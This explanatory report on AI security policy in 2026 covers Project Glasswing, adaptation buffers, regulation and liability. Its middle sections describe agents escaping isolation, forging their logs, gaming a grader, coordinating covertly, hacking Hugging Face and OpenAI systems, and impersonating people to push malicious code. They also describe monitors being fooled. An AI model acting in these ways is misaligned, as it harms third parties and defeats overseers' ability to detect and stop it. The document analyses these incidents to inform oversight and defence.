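In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to its Mythos Preview model before any general release. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

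Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. A bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Of 1,752 apparently serious flaws that experts checked by hand, 91% were real. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reports of flaws of every severity as of the same date.

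The response was somewhat better than these figures suggest. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not passed. Some patches also go out without an announcement. Companies that fix their own code can move faster, and Anthropic says customers of its security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model. Even so, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift from helping people find flaws to helping them fix software and install the fixes.

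In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic publicity move. He objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust results it would not publish in detail. Secrecy about unpatched flaws keeps the details from attackers, but it also makes the project hard to judge. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of findings after five months and found many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the list only twice, in bulk, so its dates were misleading. VulnCheck still considered AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

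Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and partly agreed with him (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Its review distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, a working method of attacking through that flaw.

Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits. On an index built from about 15 hacking benchmarks, it was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The model completed one of these in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

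The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But they were spending far more on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked code library, the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. This may also be good news, because it suggests thorough checking can leave even a very strong model with little to find.

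The clearest improvement was therefore in a skill that attackers need. Defenders benefit from it too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves them from investigating false alarms. But early users told Axios that they still need people to judge the findings and change the software (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). A hospital has to make sure that each repair doesn't break something else, whereas an attacker can use one finding in a hundred and ignore the rest.

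The head start over other developers may have been short. Axios reported in mid-May, about five weeks after the launch, that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks some comparisons with the ordinary GPT-5.5 underrated Mythos Preview, because they used an early version of it or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

### Adaptation buffers

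In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that defenders should plan around such a head start. The cost of matching any given ability falls quickly, so efforts to stop it from spreading have to become more intrusive every year. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

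Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparation doesn't have to involve AI. Her examples include training the companies that run power and water systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

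Suppose a frontier model can break into a certain kind of hospital computer, and an open-weight model will be able to do so six months later. If hospitals fix half of the remaining weak computers every three months, 25% will still be exposed when the ability spreads. If they take six months to fix each half, 50% will be. For a lag of L months and a time h to fix half of what remains, the exposed share is

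(1/2)^(L/h)

| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |

Doubling the lag helps exactly as much as doubling the speed of repair. For this reason, Toner supports modest delays in publishing new capabilities, but not withholding them permanently. She also wants better forecasts, so that repairs can begin before the dangerous model exists. If hospitals fix half of their remaining vulnerable computers every three months, about 13% will be exposed when the ability spreads if they start three months early, compared with about 40% if they start two months late.

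In the Glasswing figures, 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers had patches. If maintainers had typically known about the flaws for a month by then, and kept patching the same share of the remaining flaws each month, about 40% would still lack a patch after six months. This is a rough estimate, and the real share could be much lower if patches arrived in a rush near the 90-day deadline. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

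The formula underestimates how many systems will stay exposed, because some computers run old software that nobody maintains, and no lag is long enough to fix them. If 20% of hospital computers are like this, and every three months hospitals fix half of the others that are still exposed, 40% of the total will be exposed after six months. Hospitals would have to replace or disconnect the 20%, which costs far more than an update.

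A buffer can also end without warning. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024 as an ordinary language model. By February 2025, according to a commenter on *We Have No Plan*, 1,000 worked examples were enough to turn it cheaply into a model that reasons at length. People who had downloaded it could therefore give it abilities that nobody could have tested for at its release. Toner accepts that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, and that very fast progress could bring several threats at once.

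She limits her argument to people who misuse AI, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape control. Some measures would help with both, since a patched server keeps out a worm whether or not a criminal sent it. But these measures would do little about an economy in which people gradually lose influence, or about an agent whose owner has willingly given it access to everything.

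Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, take a similar approach to a wider range of harms. They argue that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society should supplement these controls with adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from capabilities that have already spread.

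### What has to be true for defence to win

Defenders, including those outside the largest companies, need strong systems before attackers get comparable ones. The partners in Project Glasswing can protect a small clinic by repairing the software it buys, but only if the clinic installs the update. Repairs also have to spread faster than the ability to attack, so a developer may do more for defence by making updates automatic than by finding another thousand flaws.

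Well-aligned AI systems can protect people only if the harm from the attacks they miss is bearable. If criminals make 1,000 attempts at refund fraud and defenders stop 99% of them, ten shops lose some money. If 1,000 groups try to release a pathogen that could kill millions, stopping 99% is far too few. Strong aligned systems are therefore a good reason to tolerate many careless operators when people can reverse the damage, but preventing access may still be necessary when they can't.

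Finally, defenders must be able to trust the systems that protect them. An agent with permission to repair every computer in a hospital could shut the hospital down if it were misaligned or if an attacker deceived it. In the Hugging Face break-in, the attacking agents belonged to a leading developer and were more capable than the open-weight model the defenders used.

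## Are a few large developers safer in practice?

Strong AI systems can protect people only if the companies that own them keep them under control. People who argue for leaving advanced AI to a few developers usually assume that these companies will. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and OpenAI did not find out until a week after the attack ended.

### The case for having only a few developers

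When there are only a few developers, an inspector can examine each one in depth, which no inspector could do for 10,000 small firms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got access to each company's most capable internal models, those models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored its agents.

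Large developers can also pause work to fix problems. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and moved staff to safety and security. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A three-person firm has no spare staff to reassign and might not survive a month without its product.

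A developer can withdraw a model if nobody else has a copy. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the family of models behind the attack by 23 July and locked away the weights, though it found one more version still running on 29 July.

When something goes wrong, people also know whom to question. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate demands for information from lawmakers. A Senate subcommittee then invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a hearing on 30 September. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that he declined to appear.

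### The task behind the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and is supposed to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, the flag. Agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw.

The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw can't produce the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other came from those 198.

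Each agent worked on an isolated virtual computer and should have had no contact with the internet or with other agents. But they could all install software from the same internal store. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

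According to OpenAI's technical report, the first signs of trouble came two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. Later that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the store as a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were doing the same, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

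### From a message board to an attack

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages in the store and asked for help. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At most about one in eight of the agents launched took part, since METR's report puts the number launched in the tens of thousands and METR's president told the Senate it was about 10,000.

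Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that a grader would read their logs and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they calculated.

The agents spent days trying to fool a grader that did not exist. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budget and pressed them to try risky experiments, which could ruin an agent's own task but would give the group information. The agents also learned to make their logs show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained such false entries, all apparently small tests.

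On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for several hours. They ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

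Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data.

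On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems, and agents gained full control of one of its research clusters. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model and had used credentials and code that earlier agents had left in the store. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

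OpenAI had safeguards that might have prevented this, but they were off. It had disabled the filters that block hacking to measure everything the models could do. The tests also ran without the instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses for its products, and without the monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

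OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation, so a different kind of attack might be harder to spot. But if its figures are even roughly right, a leading developer had working monitoring tools and did not use them where its agents were most dangerous, a failure that better research on monitoring would not have fixed.

### What people dispute about the incident

The two reports disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI names looking up solutions online as a primary cause. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that are trying to tamper with the grading.

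The independence of METR's investigation is also in question. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and agreed seven questions with them. The investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it notes.

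METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents read about 1,300 very long transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong forum version of METR's report, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US government's plane crash investigators have. METR says it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, but it stands by its findings.

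In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person and hides other important issues. He also describes a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki. OpenAI seems to have known about it for months without disclosing it.

A legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, asking a court to bar the company's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious.

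### The UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5

A government laboratory had a similar failure later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

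Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3%), with both GPT-5.6 Sol actions coming from that one run. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It posed as several invented people to pressure a volunteer to approve the change, but the volunteer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

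AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. Some tasks contained mistakes that made them look impossible, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

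The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed strange traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. It has found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only a careful human prevented harm.

The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful models. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also asks what the companies gain from warning about their own systems. That question is reasonable for a company that sells AI, but it applies less well to AISI, which sells no models and was reporting its own mistake.

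Both incidents happened during tests that a careless shop owner could not run, because she cannot switch off the filters on a rented frontier model. Concentration keeps the strongest models with a few developers, but those developers also run them with the fewest safeguards.

### What METR found at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that in February and March 2026, agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to become substantially more plausible within months.

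The July break-in fits this finding fairly well. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so this was not quite a rogue deployment, but for days nobody at the company understood what the agents were doing. Once staff knew, they shut the agents down quickly.

METR also tested Anthropic's defences from the inside. One of its researchers spent weeks there playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors couldn't see the researcher's notes, whereas they can usually read a model's reasoning. With access to the notes, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Monitoring a model's reasoning works only while the model reasons in language that people can follow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the Senate hearing that an OpenAI model had already produced reasoning that people could not fully understand.

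The companies took part voluntarily, and METR let any of them withdraw without public notice. They could also remove or anonymise their private information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the risk. One reader commented that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation.

The terms of outside review do seem to be improving. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. For the November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR saw much more private data and could say publicly if Anthropic had removed anything important. METR agreed that the catastrophic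 risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders can therefore disagree with a developer in public, at least when the developer gives them access.

### Can the public rely on developers' promises?

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a more flexible one.

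Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive justified the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also said the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers saw the change as a broken promise, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

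Anthropic faced the same pressure as a firm whose rival skips testing. Its promise to pause mattered most under that pressure, since a developer with no rivals would lose little by waiting, although a pause by one developer may do little good if the others overtake it. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between April and May. Revisions can make a policy stricter, but rules that a company can rewrite every month do not bind it as a law would.

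Concentration should help here, because four companies could agree to slow down together far more easily than 10,000 could. But they had not made such an agreement by the time Anthropic dropped its promise.

In November, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, a group of prominent critics attacked the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. The Center for AI Safety signed the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Other signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and, as Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Beff Jezos, a well-known advocate of faster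 AI development.

The statement says that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", but Anthropic announced the February change on its website. Its best answer on the substance is probably the one it gave then, that it would achieve little by stopping while others continued. People who disagree about how fast AI should advance signed the statement, which shows how widespread the distrust is. But the statement does not compare Anthropic's safety record with its rivals'.

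The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October for a "breach of trust". OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job.

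Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's internal investigation. But even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious, and inspectors depend on employees to tell them where to look. METR's investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers in the summer.

### How many people does it take to seize power?

A developer could keep its agents fully under control and still use them against everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let someone overthrow a government without help from soldiers and officials. The need for their help has always been a protection, because any of them could refuse or raise the alarm.

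Suppose a plot needs 1,000 helpers, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If agents replace all but ten of the helpers, that chance rises to about 90%.

Forethought's researchers describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey the leader rather than the law. Someone at a developer could secretly train a model to serve them. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

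A model with a secret loyalty is especially dangerous when everyone uses it. If a country's army, police and ministries all rely on one developer, a plotter can compromise all of them by tampering once. If they used unrelated models from five developers, the plotter would have to tamper with each one or control only part of the state.

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) expects fewer people inside the companies to know what is going on. The group that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand members, and he thinks developers that automate their research will run groups hundreds of times larger. People would then resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on AI systems to explain what was happening.

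Other measures besides having many developers can reduce the risk of a coup. Forethought's researchers want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share powerful systems with several institutions instead of one. Outsiders can check four companies more easily than thousands, and training a model to refuse gives little protection once its weights are public.

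Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, trusts decentralisation more. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease, so that people don't need a central authority to keep them safe. In nine informal polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolise it.

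The Hugging Face break-in partly supports his view. Hugging Face noticed the attack, shut the agents out and told the public before the agents' developer knew it was involved. But Hugging Face is a technology company with specialists on call, and a small clinic would probably have done much worse. His approach would also be harder to apply to engineered diseases than to software.

### Comparing the two worlds

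| | A few developers | Many operators |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of failure | Depends on the care of a few companies, which compete with one another | Almost certain somewhere every year, though most failures are small |
| Worst case | Thousands of very capable agents escape control, or a small group takes over a country | One operator causes a catastrophe cheaply, or a shared fault hits everyone at once |
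| Detection | Inspectors know where to look, but need the company's permission and may see only part of the evidence | Nobody can watch everyone, though victims and competitors may notice harm |
| Reversibility | The developer can shut a model down, but people may be unable to undo a seizure of power | People can repair most single failures, but nobody can recall downloaded weights |
| Abuse of power | A few people could turn the strongest systems against everyone else | Harder for one group to dominate, easier for small groups to do damage |

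In the first world, detection and reversibility depend on what the developer chooses to do. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff found its agents using the message board. The company had the logs, the staff and the power to stop them, but it let the run continue. An inspector with the right to enter at any time might have asked more questions, and so might a company that treated every escape from isolation as an emergency. OpenAI now says it will treat its most severe alerts that way. Under its new rule, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

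Having many operators instead of a few seems to reduce the risk of abuse of power, but only if those operators have systems strong enough to resist the leading developers. Ten thousand firms that all rent the same model would not meet this condition, because they would still depend on its developer.

The two worlds also coexist, so people face the dangers in both columns. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Whoever runs those models will decide whether to monitor them.

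## Can governments limit who runs such agents and hold operators responsible?

Governments can try to keep dangerous models away from people who might misuse them by controlling chips and published weights before anyone gets hurt. They can also hold operators responsible for what their agents do, but lawsuits mostly work after the harm is done, and they need a defendant who can be found and can pay.

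A small fraud shows how much each approach can do. Suppose a three-person travel firm in Portugal downloads a Chinese open-weight model, adapts it into an agent and gives it a monthly booking target. The agent starts taking $300 deposits for unavailable holiday flats. Before the firm notices, 2,000 people in Portugal, the United States and Brazil have paid a total of $600,000. The firm has spent most of this on advertising and has $50,000 left.

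### Restricting the release of weights

A government could ban developers from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of ability. The ban would work fully only if it applied almost everywhere. Luong notes that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so an American ban would not have changed what the Portuguese firm could download. Companies in countries with a ban could also run published models through subsidiaries abroad.

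Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. After a closed model gains a dangerous new ability, the United States, China and the European Union would have only those months to notice it, negotiate a ban and start enforcing it.

Model weights can leak even when developers try to keep them private. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within about a week the weights leaked on the message board 4chan. If 20 organisations hold a dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance a year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

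After a model leaks, the authorities would have to police everyone with a copy. Decades of copyright law have not stopped people from sharing pirated films, and images of child abuse still circulate despite severe penalties. Preventing nearly all use of a leaked model would probably take harsh punishments and searches of private computers, which few people would accept before a catastrophe.

These difficulties matter most if a ban has to stop everyone. A ban with gaps could still change what careless firms do, because most of them obey the law. The travel firm wanted a cheap model and didn't specifically need open weights. If Portugal had banned open-weight models, the firm would probably have rented a model from a developer who could look for signs of fraud and close the account.

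But the ban would also take open-weight models away from every honest firm and researcher in the country. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), companies argue that such models widen access, encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. These companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, but safety researchers outside the large developers also depend on published weights.

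Requiring tests before release would be much less burdensome than a ban. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation standards they checked, and most met none. The US government has a voluntary safety review for new models, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. If so, the review leaves out the models that, unlike closed ones, nobody can recall after release.

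### Chips and cloud customers

Chips are easier to control than files. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, owners would report resales, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. A chip could also estimate its location by timing signals from known landmarks, and shut down unless it regularly received a coded permission. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not end it.

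The United States already restricts chip exports, but Chinese companies could get round the rules by renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap, effective 19 November. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

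These controls mainly affect who can train new models. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, says Chinese developers build their models partly with smuggled chips and overseas data centres, so better enforcement might delay the next strong open-weight model. It would not affect the model the travel firm already has, which runs on one rented server.

Cloud companies could check their customers' identities and purposes, as banks do, but a law that required this only for customers renting 1,000 chips or more would miss the firm, which rents eight. If the firm instead paid a hosting company by the token, and each of the 2,000 dishonest conversations used 50,000 tokens at $1 per million, the computing for the whole fraud would cost $100. A rule that applied to customers who spend that little would have to cover almost everybody.

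Checks make more sense when they restrict access to a particular dangerous ability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would let a verified virologist use functions that a new anonymous account could not, and would cut off customers who tried to get around the safeguards. These controls work only for models that people rent.

### Non-proliferation or resilience?

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for an international agreement against publishing models that match expert virologists, rather than a ban on all capable open-weight models. It argues that terrorists are harder to deter with threats than states are, so states have to limit what terrorists can do. Developers would also secure private weights well enough to stop terrorist groups from stealing them and employees from releasing them on principle. The paper argues that keeping out a superpower's best spies would be implausible, and that trying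 would drive away foreign researchers.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against such restrictions. Like Toner, they argue that restrictions get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. If restrictions left only a few suppliers, more products would share the same flaws, much as worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. They also argue that a society that relies on keeping models secret will be badly prepared when one leaks.

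Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. Some of their proposals should help however AI develops, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents. Others, such as encouraging open releases, would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this risk and would pursue such proposals cautiously.

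In 2026 they argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restrictions can gain a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to control open releases, then access to rented models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

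Encryption is a favourable example for them because it is mainly used for protection and no single misuse of it could kill millions. A few extra months to adapt may also be valuable. Their second essay points to a weakness in their position. Resilience needs money from legislators and years of cooperation between many agencies, and the American government is poor at securing either. Restricting a handful of companies is much simpler, which may be why politicians find it tempting.

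For the travel fraud, neither side would recommend banning the model. They disagree most about pathogens. Narayanan and Kapoor would restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which also helps against attackers who never use AI. Governments could also make a narrow agreement on virology models, which would require far less policing than a ban on every capable model. But the agreement would probably not last forever, so governments would eventually have to rely mostly on the restrictions on materials.

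### Identifying agents and recording what they do

Once an agent is running, the authorities need to know whose it is. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, examine three ways to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used:

- An identifier attached to an agent's messages or requests shows that an agent sent them. It can also show which agent, which model it runs on and who is responsible for it.
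- Real-time monitoring looks for trouble while the agent is working. The monitor does not have to store anything.
- Activity logs record what the agent received and did, so that investigators can reconstruct events later.

In the travel case, a customer in Brazil could have learned from an identifier that she was dealing with the agent of a named Portuguese firm. A monitor might have detected the agent taking a second deposit for the same flat. The logs would show when the fraud began and what the firm had told the agent to do. Incident reports would connect complaints from unconnected people in three countries, which the firm's own logs could not do.

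All of this is easiest when a company hosts agents for its customers, because the company already sees all the agents' inputs and outputs. The travel firm runs its own agent and might keep no logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks, booking sites and other services could refuse agents without an acceptable identifier. This reaches small operators better than a check on large cloud customers, because even a tiny firm's agent has to use other people's systems to be useful.

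Companies have started to build such systems. Visa and Google both introduced protocols in 2025. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved shopping agents sign their requests so that a shop can check which agent it is dealing with. Google's Agent Payments Protocol keeps a signed record of what the customer authorised. Some businesses would rather not deal with agents at all. The Record reported in November 2026 that United Airlines would block customers from using them, citing cyber threats.

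An agent can avoid these checks by using a website as a person would. The site would then have to ask every visitor to prove they are human, which is inconvenient, and a capable agent might steal or forge the proof.

Identifiers and logs also threaten privacy. If an assistant reads its owner's email and pays her bills, its log records much of her private life. Chan and colleagues warn that because a few companies dominate cloud computing, monitoring all their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. They suggest collecting less data where the risk is low and letting investigators see a named person's records only when they have a good reason. A law could also require identifiers for businesses but not for personal assistants, or only for risky services such as laboratories that handle pathogens.

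Competition also suffers if banks accept agents from only three approved companies, because everyone who wants an agent to handle money then has to use one of the three. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates automatically, as a possible model for open identifiers. But a swindler can get a free certificate as easily as anyone else. An identifier helps fraud victims only if somebody verifies who owns the agent, and that verification makes the identifier more expensive and intrusive.

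### Liability and insurance

Under an ordinary negligence rule, the victims would have to show that the travel firm failed to take reasonable care, which could mean arguing over how much testing a three-person firm should do. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for the harm its agent caused however careful it had been, so the victims would only have to show that the agent caused their loss.

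Operators have had little success in blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in civil cases by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

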